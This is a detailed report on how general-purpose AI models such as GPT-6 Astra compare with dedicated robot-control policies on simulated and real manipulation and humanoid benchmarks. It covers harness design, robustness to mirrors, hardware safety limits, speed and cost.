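| Push a T-shaped block into place (push_T) | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
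| Insert tubes into a rack (insert_tubes) | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0.0% | 58.7% |
| Complete a mahjong set | 0.0% | 90.0% |

Arranging digits and solving an equation take some thought but only simple movements, so they suit a language model. Understanding wasn't enough for the mahjong task. In one attempt, Astra picked out the tile that matched its opponent's, which requires knowing the game, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. In the tower task, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. It also missed objects moving along a conveyor belt.

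Astra can handle movement as well as reasoning on some tasks. Folding clothes takes careful movement with both arms, and Astra scored 76.4 out of 100 on it, while the best of the four strongest dedicated policies scored 57.5. At stacking blocks, Astra scored 88.1 and the best of those policies scored 26.5. These scores are not success rates. Astra did worst on tasks where a small error ruins the whole attempt, such as getting a tube into a hole or pouring without spilling.

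Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether these failures came from a poor understanding of physics, poor visual perception or the harness. Astra had no depth sensor, and the harness kept only the two latest sets of images, which could hurt performance on Memory tasks in particular. The harness also gave Astra no new images until each movement had finished.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Astra had some advantages over the dedicated policies, including the harness's written description of each task and the stages used to score progress. Nobody reran the 40 policies with the same text. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's training data, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that it included material about the benchmark.

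The dedicated policies had a different and probably larger advantage. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* points out that developers usually train their policies on demonstrations that come with a benchmark. A policy may therefore have been trained on many successful recordings of a RoboDojo task before being tested on it. Many of the policies still failed most of the time, which is striking if they had this training.

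Zhang and colleagues ran each general model once, with one random seed, and copied the dedicated policies' results from the leaderboard on 10 September. They also used only one simulator. They had to stop their tests on real robots for safety reasons, so the ranking applies only to simulation.

### Who leads now

Both kinds of model have improved since then. Astra's biggest published improvement comes from a better harness. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the harness was causing many of Astra's failures, so in *JustRUA* they changed it one part at a time. Because a full run of 2,100 attempts would have been too expensive to repeat for every change, they used 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks, with extra attempts at the tasks whose results varied most.

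These are the changes they kept, each added to the ones before it:

| Harness | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 | 22.5% |
| Run in Codex, keeping every image | 34.7 | 27.1% |
| Stop each movement after 20 steps | 38.0 | 31.0% |
| Add compact readings from the robot | 39.8 | 33.3% |
| Add estimated depth | 42.4 | 35.4% |
| Let Astra calculate positions in code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% |

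The success rate in the first row comes from the full 2,100 attempts, where Astra scored 29.0. Its score on the smaller test was almost the same, so that test seems to be a reasonable substitute for the full one.

The gains came from fairly ordinary fixes. The path planner sometimes produced a wild swing of the arm, and the original harness let it finish before Astra saw anything. Stopping every movement after about 0.8 seconds gave Astra a chance to correct it. Astra also often closed the gripper on nothing because it misjudged distance. In one round of 42 attempts, reviewers counted 41 empty grasps without depth images and 16 with them. Another AI model estimated depth from the ordinary colour images, and its estimates could be wrong by tens of centimetres.

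Astra did worse when it had to give movements relative to the gripper's current position and when it chose from a menu of named skills. Raising its reasoning effort from medium to high didn't improve its score.

With the improved harness, Astra outscored every dedicated policy on the September leaderboard in every category. The margin was smallest in Precision, where Astra scored 29.1 and the best dedicated policy had scored 28.25. In Long-horizon tasks, another of its earlier weak points, Astra scored 52.2 against 44.12. DM0.5 no longer leads when the Open category is left out. Astra averages 49.9 across the other four categories, compared with 30.5 for DM0.5.

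The score of 50.3 is probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues chose which changes to keep using the same 111 attempts they then used for the final score. Some of the changes may have suited those attempts by luck. Wang and colleagues describe the smaller test as a way to compare designs, not as a replacement for the full evaluation. Still, a gain of more than 20 points is too large for such luck to explain most of it, and the September results clearly understated what Astra could do.

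Dedicated policies have improved too. In November, a team at Peking University tested Astra and four trained policies on eight RoboDojo tasks as part of a study about mirrors. None of the four had been on the leaderboard in September. Under normal conditions, VPP2 succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, WALL-OSS in 67.5%, Rex-M1 Preview in 66.7%, Astra in 65.0% and Awomo-0.5 in 60.8%. The team chose the eight tasks partly because policies on the leaderboard did well at them, so these figures don't predict results on all 42, but the newer policies can match Astra on tasks that suit them.

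Astra's November results are ahead of the September leaderboard on the full range of tasks, and Astra is about level with newer dedicated policies on eight easier ones. Neither study ran the improved harness and the newest policies on all 42 tasks, so neither can show which kind of model currently leads. Galbot's hybrid of Astra and π0.5 can't show this either, because it depends on both kinds of model and its 48% success rate in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* covers only a subset of the tasks.

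#### What happens with more time

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives a much higher RoboDojo figure for Astra, 81.9%, with two conditions changed. Astra could use notes it had made from demonstrations, as in the study's tests with π0.5, and it had up to ten times as many steps to finish each task.

RoboDojo normally stops an attempt after at most 500 control steps, or about 20 seconds of robot movement. When the team let the same attempts continue, the success rate roughly tripled, and about three-quarters of the unfinished attempts ended in success. Precision tasks improved most. Astra often detected a miss and tried again, so many of its failures under the normal limit came from running out of time.

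The 81.9% isn't comparable with DM0.5's 19.34%. The study compares Astra with published results for other methods under the normal step limit. A dedicated policy might also succeed more often with ten times as long, though one that keeps repeating the same mistake would gain little. The extra time also matters less in simulation than in a warehouse, where someone may be waiting for the robot.

### Nvidia's Astranomy study

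Nvidia researchers found a wider gap on another benchmark, RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They released the results on 14 October under the name Astranomy. A later paper, *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026), lists its authors as Yang, Khetan and Zhang, while 未尽研究 credits Jim Fan's team.

The researchers tried Astra in three roles. It controlled the robot directly, controlled it through an agent program, or supervised a dedicated model. According to Song's article in Huxiu, these were the main results:

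| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Astra through Codex | 74.8% |
| Astra, direct calls to the model | 66.3% |
| Lakeside, the best dedicated policy on the leaderboard | 51% |

According to 未尽研究, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave Astra tools and a continuous record of what had happened so far. Codex doesn't control the robot arm itself. The researchers used the same Astra with and without Codex, and it was ahead of Lakeside even without Codex.

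The results don't show how much of the 8.5-point gain came from the longer record and how much from the tools. In the later RoboDojo tests, Wang and colleagues switched off Codex's own tools and used it only to hold the conversation. Moving Astra into Codex didn't help by itself, but Astra's score rose by five points when Codex also kept every earlier image. Memory of the current attempt therefore probably accounts for at least part of the gain on RoboLab too, although the two benchmarks have different tasks.

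Song's article doesn't describe how Lakeside's developers trained it, but they can't have used demonstrations from the benchmark, because RoboLab, unlike RoboDojo, doesn't provide a training set. On RoboLab, a dedicated policy therefore has to apply what it learned elsewhere to tasks it hasn't practised, just as Astra does. This is probably one reason why Astra's lead was 15 points there under direct control and only three on RoboDojo. The RoboLab comparison is more relevant to a home robot, while RoboDojo is closer to the situation of a factory robot, whose owner can record demonstrations of its one job.

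未尽研究 also reports that Astra did about as well with vague instructions as with standard ones when it worked through an agent. That would be useful because people rarely describe a chore precisely.

### The mirror test

Most benchmarks test a policy in scenes that look much like its training data. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Peking University study that compared Astra with the four newer policies, added mirrors to its scenes. The researchers kept the eight tasks and the objects' starting positions the same, then placed one mirror at the edge of the table, placed two along adjacent sides, or made the tabletop reflective.

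All five did worse with mirrors, but Astra lost much less than the others:

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |

Averaged over the three kinds of mirror, Astra's success rate fell by 10.8 percentage points, while the rates of the other four fell by 40.6 to 56.7 points. Astra's figures are less precise because it made only 40 attempts in each setting, compared with 120 for the others. Its small drop with one kind of mirror was a single extra failure. Still, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's average drop ends at 20 points, and the intervals for the others all start above 34.

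Robots mainly failed by reaching for an object's reflection, misjudging where the real object was, or hitting the mirror. A mirror is also a physical obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with non-reflective panels of the same shape. The reflections were clearly a bigger problem than the obstacle. In the setting with two mirrors, WALL-OSS failed with the mirrors but succeeded with the panels in 25 attempts, and the reverse happened in only two. For Awomo-0.5, the figures were 42 and three.

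Astra hit the mirrors more often than any of the others. With two mirrors, it touched one in 85% of attempts and still succeeded in more than half. A collision does no damage in a simulator, but on a real robot it could break the mirror.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking, because the policies had different limits on how long they could try. Astra may have done better partly because it had more chances to notice a missed grasp and correct it. It has presumably also learned about mirrors from text and images, which could help it tell which cup is real. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

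Still, the test supports general models on an important point. The five models started with similar success rates, but those trained on robot data lost most of their ability when a mirror appeared. Few people would buy a home robot that stopped working near a polished table. Adding mirrors to the training data might well fix this problem, but homes contain many other things that nobody thought to include.

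### What a fairer comparison would need

The choice of harness can change a model's score by more than the gap between general-purpose and dedicated models. In September, Astra scored about four points higher than DM0.5 on RoboDojo, and two months later a different harness raised Astra's score by more than 20 points. Dedicated policies' scores also depend on settings such as how many actions the robot carries out before it looks again. A fair test would let both sides tune their systems on a separate set of tasks, then freeze them before anyone runs the scored tasks.

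Both sides should also have the same information about those tasks. One version of the test could give both sides demonstrations, which Astra would read and the dedicated policies would train on. Another could provide no demonstrations, as on RoboLab. It would be harder to give the dedicated policies the written descriptions that Zhang and colleagues gave Astra, because a policy trained on short commands may not be able to use a page of text. It would be simpler to run Astra without the descriptions and see how much worse it does.

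The same applies to time, so if Astra may have ten times as many steps, DM0.5 should too. The benchmark should also keep its clock running while a model computes its next action, which RoboDojo doesn't do. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* presents a prototype that does. Objects in it can move while Astra is computing, so Astra may act on an outdated view of the scene. The prototype also bases its tasks on what people say they need and provides no demonstrations of them.

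Researchers should report results by category as well as a single average, since one category decided the September ranking. They should also repeat the runs and test all the systems at about the same time. Rerunning DM0.5, the four newer policies and Astra with the improved harness on all 42 RoboDojo tasks would take 2,100 attempts per system, or 12,600 in total. That is a lot of computation, but it would compare systems that people can use now, instead of comparing November's Astra with September's dedicated policies.

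## How general models do on real arms and simulated humanoids

Real robot arms sag under their own weight and drift out of calibration, and a camera's angle can make an object appear slightly out of place. Simulators may not reproduce these problems well, so a model that does well on RoboDojo could still fail on a real robot. In tests on real arms, general models could do a surprising range of jobs, but how often they finished depended heavily on how much time and which tools the researchers gave them. One team had to stop because Astra's movements were breaking the equipment.

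### Nine models on the same robot

The broadest comparison on real hardware comes from Robocurve, a group that tests general models on robots. Leet and colleagues gave nine models control of a two-armed robot built by I2RT. Four were from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and three from Google. The team ran some models at several levels of reasoning effort or service speed, for 15 versions in all. Each version attempted each of six tasks 20 times, for a total of 1,800 trials.

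The tasks came from RoboDojo but used real objects. The robot had to stack bowls, put three objects in a safe and close it, sort objects, cap a pen, pack and pour toy fruit, and stand bottles upright.

The models controlled the robot directly, using images from three cameras to choose target positions for both arms. A trial ended when the model declared the task finished, gave up, used all 40 of its actions or caused a hardware fault.

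Few trials ended with a finished task, so Leet and colleagues mainly report partial-credit scores. In the safe task, for example, each object in the safe was worth 25%, and closing the lid with all three inside brought the score to 100%. The strongest models averaged 45–48% across the six tasks. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.5% at high reasoning effort.

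Small differences between these scores mean little. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.9 points lower when the team switched it to a faster service at the same reasoning effort, though faster service shouldn't make a model worse at stacking bowls.

The scores are also slightly high, because each trial kept its highest score even if the robot later undid the work. GPT-6 Astra graded every trial from the camera footage, including its own. This is an obvious weakness, although Astra did not rank itself first.

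### How the trials failed

The models usually identified the right next step, but most trials failed because the model ran out of actions. A weaker model might use five or six of its 40 actions trying to pick up one object.

Missed grasps were the main reason. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing in 64% and 59% of their attempts, compared with 32–39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time, but averaged 6.7 actions to position the gripper. It also tended to overestimate the width of objects and leave the gripper too far open to hold them.

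The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to pinch one side. The side was so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held a bowl, and the only reliable way to check was to lift. The five stronger models consistently checked this way and finished the task in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker ones often misread the gripper, let go of a bowl they were already holding and tried again. They finished in at most 25% of trials.

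When a stronger model scored low, it had usually made a mistake it couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table or bumping the safe shut before everything was inside. In one trial, Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen lid on its curved surface, and the lid shot out of the gripper and landed out of reach.

All nine models almost always failed to stand the bottles up. In 180 trials using each model's best version, the robot stood one bottle upright six times and never stood up both. Much of the difficulty came from the setup. The bottles were so far away that the robot's arms were almost fully stretched, and the software let the grippers tilt only about 34 degrees either way.

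This one task had a large effect on the averages. A model that averaged 58% on the other five tasks and scored zero on the bottles would average 48% overall.

### How fast the scores are rising

Newer models usually scored higher, and Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. To calculate this, they took only the record-setting versions, meaning those that had outscored every version released before them or at the same time. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the scores:

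ln(score) = a + b × release date in days

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ b

A doubling time of 53.9 days means that b is about 0.0129, so the best score grew by about 1.3% a day.

The team checked how much the doubling time depended on luck. For each version and task, they drew 20 scores at random from the 20 real ones, with repeats allowed. They then worked out which versions would have set records with the new scores and fitted the line again. They repeated this 20,000 times, and 95% of the doubling times fell between 36.1 and 59.5 days.

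Gemini 4 Argon is the main reason the range is so wide. It beat Opus 5.5 by so little that it set a record in only 45% of the rounds. The estimates centred on 53 days in those rounds and 42 days in the others. Counting Argon makes progress look slower because it adds a later release with almost the same score. Leaving out one record-setter at a time gave estimates from 44.3 to 61.1 days.

These ranges account for luck in the trials and the choice of record-setters, but not the choice of tasks. A different set of six tasks might give a different trend, especially if none was as awkward as the bottles.

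The trend also can't continue for long, because a score can't exceed 100%. One more doubling would take the best score from 48.4% to 96.8%. The fitted line would reach 100% about 56 days after Gemini 4 Argon came out.

The ratio of progress made to progress still missing, or score ÷ (100 − score), is a better long-run measure because it has no upper limit. If that ratio doubled three times from its present value, the best score would rise to 65%, then 79%, then 88%. This example is not a forecast, but it shows how progress could remain fast while the score rose more slowly.

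Playground similarly avoids the ceiling by tracking the best system's odds of beating π0. Its index of relative capability rose more than ninefold in the three months to late November, after rising 2.4-fold in the whole year before. Playground attributes the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both newer than the models in Robocurve's study. It also says most real-robot tasks are still unsolved.

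### Much higher success with more time

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, got far better results from the same make of arm. They ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and gave it up to two hours per trial. Ordinary pick-and-place tasks turned out to be too easy, so they chose harder ones:

| Task | Successes | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37 minutes |
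| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 minutes |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 21 minutes |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 minutes |
| Turn six dice to a chosen number | 10 of 10 | 38 minutes |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 minutes |
| Fold a towel, one end at a time | 5 of 5 | 51 minutes |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21 minutes |

Astra succeeded in 64 of 70 trials overall, and at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight rows. The researchers judged the results themselves by checking the finished objects and the recordings.

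In the assembly task, Astra had to put a long pin into a tube with only 0.73 mm to spare on each side. Its instructions were a video of a person doing the task, and it had to work out which parts belonged together.

Astra could specify target positions, as in Robocurve's test, and could also write and run its own programs during a trial. A wrist camera measured depth as well as colour. In one assembly run, Astra wrote a program that used the depth readings to work out the angle of the pin in its gripper. It used the pin's length to estimate where the tip was and calculated a corrected position for the gripper. The arm didn't quite reach that position, so Astra changed the request and carried on.

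In another run, a tube fell over when the robot let go of it. Astra picked it up again with the gripper tilted 15 degrees, set it down upright and moved the gripper away to check that it would stay.

This kind of recovery seems to matter a great deal on real hardware. Jia and colleagues also tried ASPIRE, Nvidia's system in which a model writes and debugs a robot program in advance. They used Astra for both systems, and let ASPIRE refine its program on the real arm before the final test. The finished program then had to run without further help from the model:

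| Task | ASPIRE in simulation | ASPIRE on the real arm | Astra working live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of parts | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Four pairs of parts | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pyramid | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The researchers adapted ASPIRE to their own robot, and its developers might have got better results from it. But a program that built the pyramid every time in simulation built it only once in ten attempts on the real arm. ASPIRE's simulation scores in the 90s with newer models are therefore a poor guide to how well its finished programs would work in a real kitchen. Astra did much better when it could keep looking at the scene and change its plan.

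The approach also worked with other models. On the task with two pairs of parts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all five trials, as Astra did. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in three. Of two smaller OpenAI models, Terra succeeded in one and Luna in none. On an easier task, packing four objects in a box, Astra and an open model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both succeeded in all five trials. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran on local computers, so this kind of control doesn't have to depend on OpenAI's servers.

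### Why the results differ

The difference between 48% and 91% (64 successes out of 70) can't be due to the arms, since both teams used the same make, and the models can't account for much of it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were among the four weaker models in Robocurve's test, yet both succeeded in every trial of the assembly task with two pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also succeeded in seven of ten trials on the pyramid.

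Time is probably the biggest factor. Leet and colleagues stopped each trial after 40 actions, which took several minutes. They think more actions would almost certainly have led to more finished tasks, except perhaps with the bottles, but they set the limit because a robot that takes twenty minutes over a small job isn't very practical. Jia and colleagues tested whether Astra could do the job at all, and it does much better by that standard.

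A model's tools also affect how well it does. Robocurve's models had to estimate positions from images, whereas Astra could measure them with a depth camera and do the geometry in code. Adding these two tools had already improved Astra's results on RoboDojo in simulation.

华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulated test, in which researchers removed one of the model's sources of information at a time. Without feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, the model's success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and it needed 35.6 decisions per attempt instead of 16.7. Removing depth information also reduced success to 80%. Without a record of its earlier actions, the model put a block in a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same failed attempt to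 place it.

All four models in that test also did worse when the researchers added noise to the images or blocked part of the view, which suggests that cheap or dirty cameras would cause problems.

#### Easy and precise tasks

A model's success rate can change sharply with the task, even when everything else stays the same. Robocurve's first test of Astra, in September, used two tasks. According to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, while Fable 5.1 succeeded in eight. Astra fit a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20 trials.

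In many of the failures, Astra found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the slot, but couldn't line it up for the last few millimetres. A bowl is a large target, so an error of a centimetre rarely matters.

The pin and tube task shows that Astra can do precise work on a real arm. For that task, it had depth readings, its own programs and plenty of time. Nobody can say which of the three made the difference without a trial of the puzzle under the same conditions.

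*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found that the way a model gives commands also matters. On a two-armed robot from another manufacturer, Astra succeeded in 90% of trials at a difficult object-selection task when it worked from camera images and chose the movements, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier version of the task. A fixed list may leave out the small correction that a particular grasp needs. Toropov published these results on the website of Toloka, which sells AI training data and evaluation services.

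#### Simulation compared with real arms

Bowl stacking is one of the few tasks that researchers have tried both in simulation and on real arms. Astra scored an average of 66.5 out of 100 in RoboDojo's simulator. In Robocurve's test, Astra and the other four strong models finished the task in at least 70% of real trials. In real trials by Zhang and colleagues, Astra finished it once in four attempts.

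The setups differed too much to compare precisely, but good results in simulation clearly can carry over to real arms. Simulation doesn't predict how often that will happen on a particular robot.

These tests also don't show whether general models beat dedicated ones on real hardware, because neither Robocurve nor Jia and colleagues ran a VLA on their tasks.

### Broken equipment and limits on movement

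The worst real-world results come from Zhang and colleagues, who had ranked Astra first on RoboDojo. They planned to follow up with RoboDojo's official tests on real robots, but stopped because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe or physically unreasonable commands. Some of these commands damaged hardware, but nobody was hurt.

The team kept 33 trials from 12 tasks, run on three types of arm. One trial, with the bowls, was a complete success. Four others received partial credit, and the other 28 received none. Videos of those 28 often show the robot approaching, gripping or carrying an object without finishing the task. The researchers thought Astra understood the tasks better than it could carry them out safely.

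Two dedicated policies, OpenWAM-α and π0.5, have success rates of 24.4% and 12.8% on the full 18-task official test. Astra succeeded in one of 33 trials, but comparing that result with theirs isn't fair, because Zhang and colleagues kept a selection of trials from around the time they stopped and didn't run all the tasks.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues' software rejected unreachable targets, but they say it didn't guarantee safe movement. A gripper can hit the table, the other arm or a person on its way to a valid target. They recommend independent safety checks and a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the model's decisions.

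Robocurve added two checks between the model and the motors. One kept every command within the arms' physical limits, so it changed a command to open a gripper too wide into one to open it fully. The other limited how far an arm could move in one action, to prevent sudden large movements that could damage equipment or injure someone nearby. The models could also give up on a task they classified as unsafe.

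Limiting the distance of each movement makes mistakes smaller and gives the model new images before the next movement. But a long reach may use several of the 40 actions. The limit also doesn't detect obstacles, so a gripper that moves only a few centimetres at a time can still crush a cup.

A model that moves an arm carefully can still cause problems if it takes too long to plan. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes left an arm stretched out while it planned its next move. The motors had to hold the arm up against gravity, and occasionally one overheated and ended the trial.

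In the study by Jia and colleagues, the robot's controller also enforced limits on workspace and motion. A faster version of their system let Astra send several actions at once, but stopped the sequence if a measurement failed or the arm didn't end up where it should. Astra then received new images before continuing. With these checks in place, this version succeeded in 24 of 25 trials.

Hobbyists face the same problem with cheaper equipment. *Getting out of the way* (Bercik, 2026) describes using Astra to set up a $415 robot arm at home. Much of the early work went into software that cut power to the motors when it detected an overload, and the first movements were very small. This cutoff acts after contact, when a motor is already straining, so it complements Robocurve's limits on movement.

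These precautions probably explain part of why some teams could finish their tests and Zhang and colleagues could not. But the teams also used different arms, cameras and tasks, and nobody has run the same trials with and without the precautions. That experiment would be useful to anyone who wants a general model to control a robot at home, though it could damage the robot.

### Robots with legs

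A robot standing on two legs can't wait nearly as long for its next command as an arm bolted to a table can, because it may fall over. Results for legged robots therefore depend even more on which parts of the movement the general model controls.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave language models control of simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, a robot arm and a real Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot. They ran the tests in July, before Astra came out. The models sent commands straight to the motors in some tests and gave higher-level instructions in others. According to Leet and colleagues' summary, direct control was improving but was still less reliable than having the model write code or train and direct another policy.

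Someone later had Astra directly control a simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, by setting its joint positions 50 times for every second of movement. The simulator had to pause during every call to the model, which would not be possible with a real robot, and 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking, according to 虎嗅网.

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a more practical set of commands for a mobile humanoid: walk, turn, move a hand by a number of centimetres, rotate a wrist or close the hand. In one recording, the robot walks to a red object and picks it up. In a longer one, it walks, sits down and picks up an object from its seat. The team didn't calculate a success rate, and says the recordings don't establish how the lower-level controller carried out each command.

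They also had Astra set joint positions on a two-armed humanoid. It could move both rigid and soft objects, but it failed to put toast in a slot and spilled some water when pouring. Operators noted that Astra sometimes described the right correction too late to make it.

#### Artificial Analysis's humanoid test

The largest test of recent general models on a humanoid comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company first tested models on physical arms in its own laboratory and published a preview of that work, AA-Robotics v0.1, in October. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published in November, tested models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands.

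The test has ten tasks based on housework and light industrial work. A model first practiced each task for five episodes and could save notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and with changes to details such as the melody to play or the height of the shelf. It started each new scene with only the files it had saved during practice.

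These were the results for the three best models:

| Model | Successful episodes | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 100 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 of 100 | 53.7 |

Astra's lead is too large to be likely luck, but the gap between the other two could easily be chance.

Success varied greatly by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package, and most usually played the full melody on a toy piano. Astra also succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Those three tasks and navigation account for 40 of its 61 successes.

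Household chores went much worse. Together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Pressing a piano key takes accurate aim but no grip, while loading a dishwasher requires the robot to grip a dish, carry it and let go at the right angle. Astra had similar trouble with the simulated hands in Galbot's tests.

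#### What the models controlled

Artificial Analysis describes the setup as language models "directly controlling a humanoid". Each model worked inside a coding agent, so it could view the scene, choose the robot's actions and write code to carry them out. It could also reuse code written during practice in the scored episodes. This control was less direct than in Robocurve's test.

The difference matters most for walking. A humanoid has to adjust its balance many times a second, much faster than a large language model can reply. In the Go1 experiment, the simulator paused for each reply. Without such pauses, faster software has to keep the robot upright between the model's decisions, as pretrained controllers did in Galbot's humanoid tests. The perfect navigation results are therefore good evidence that general models can choose a safe route through a room, but weak evidence that they can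 keep a humanoid balanced.

The humanoids in both studies were simulated, so a fall did no damage and a failed chore affected no one. The dedicated model Helix 2.5 has a 56% success rate at chores in real homes, which is lower than Astra's 61% but much harder to achieve.

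## Whether general models are fast and cheap enough

A general model can finish a job but take too long for anyone to pay for it. Someone in the robot industry told 徐 that most online videos of Astra controlling robots have to be sped up 16 or even 32 times to be watchable.

### Where the time goes

For each decision, the robot sends its camera images to a data centre, the model reasons about them, the reply comes back, and the robot moves. Sending data is usually quick. If three compressed images total 300 kilobytes, a connection that uploads 20 megabits a second sends them in 0.12 seconds, and the reply may be only a few numbers for each arm.

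Reasoning takes much longer. Xu Huazhe, the Tsinghua roboticist, blames Astra's very long chain of thought, the text it works through before it answers. He says it thinks for about as long on simple tasks as on complicated ones. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested Astra on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The model spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single attempt to pick up and drop an object took more than an hour.

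These pauses do little harm when a robot is stacking bowls, because the bowls stay where they are. But a walking robot can't stop mid-step while a model computes where to put its foot, and a robot catching a ball has to plan the catch while the ball is moving.

Many household jobs fall in between. The same team put Astra in a simulated flat where time kept passing while it reasoned. Astra was watching an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and the egg had charred by the time the burner went off, about 90 seconds after the egg had set.

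### How long one call takes

According to 徐, Nvidia's Astranomy study measured an average of 18.56 seconds per call when Astra controlled a robot directly. RoboDojo's controller runs 25 times a second, so each step lasts 40 milliseconds:

18.56 s ÷ 0.04 s = 464 steps

During those 464 steps, the robot has to stand still or carry on with an old plan.

Calls took even longer in other studies. In *RoboICL* (2026), Astra took about 36 seconds per call on a picking task and 52 on a block-aligning task. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 30 seconds of simulated robot locomotion required 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each. The calls took about two hours and 46 minutes in total, and the physics was paused during each one.

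The dedicated model π0 computes 50 actions in 73 milliseconds, about 250 times faster than an 18.56-second call. It could plausibly run on board a robot.

The gap is smaller over a whole task. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra averaged 7.8 minutes per attempt on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus, about nine times as long as starVLA, a family of dedicated models. On RoboDojo, Astra averaged 28.4 minutes, more than ten times as long. The test settings were not directly comparable, but a smaller gap makes sense because Astra can request a long movement in one call and both kinds of model have to wait for the arm to move.

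### The four-hour pen holder

徐 also reports that Astra took more than four hours and $55 to put pens in a holder. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives these figures as averages over five attempts in simulation. All five succeeded, and each used 263 minutes of computing and 55 million tokens on average.

The team had allowed ten times the usual number of robot steps. By the time the attempts reached the usual limit, they had taken an average of 99 minutes and 21 million tokens. The $55 is also an estimate, based on a rule of thumb of $1 per million tokens. The team used that rate because about 98% of the tokens in the study were repeated input, which costs less than new input.

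Even so, the pen holder is not an extreme case. Across all 42 RoboDojo tasks, attempts within the usual limit averaged 55 minutes of computing for 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement. For simple jobs like the LIBERO-Long++ tasks, time is a bigger problem than money. Astra succeeded at these easier tasks more than 97% of the time for about $1 per attempt, but each attempt still took nearly an hour.

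### Time and cost on real arms

Robocurve's tests give the best figures for real hardware. Leet and colleagues divided the total time and model cost of all trials, including failures, by the number of subtasks completed, such as putting a single object in a safe.

| Model | Minutes per subtask | Cost per subtask | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ultrafast service | 1.1 | $4.51 | $245 |
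| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.7 | $1.22 | $43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard service | 1.9 | $1.67 | $53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | $0.38 | $5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.5 | $0.97 | $7 |

All five rows are for high reasoning effort. The last column is the cost per subtask multiplied by the number of subtasks completed in an hour.

No model was both the fastest and the cheapest. Argon scored highest but was the slowest model tested. A person paid $20 an hour who needed five seconds for a subtask would cost about three cents, and even Gemini 3.8 Flash costs more than ten times that.

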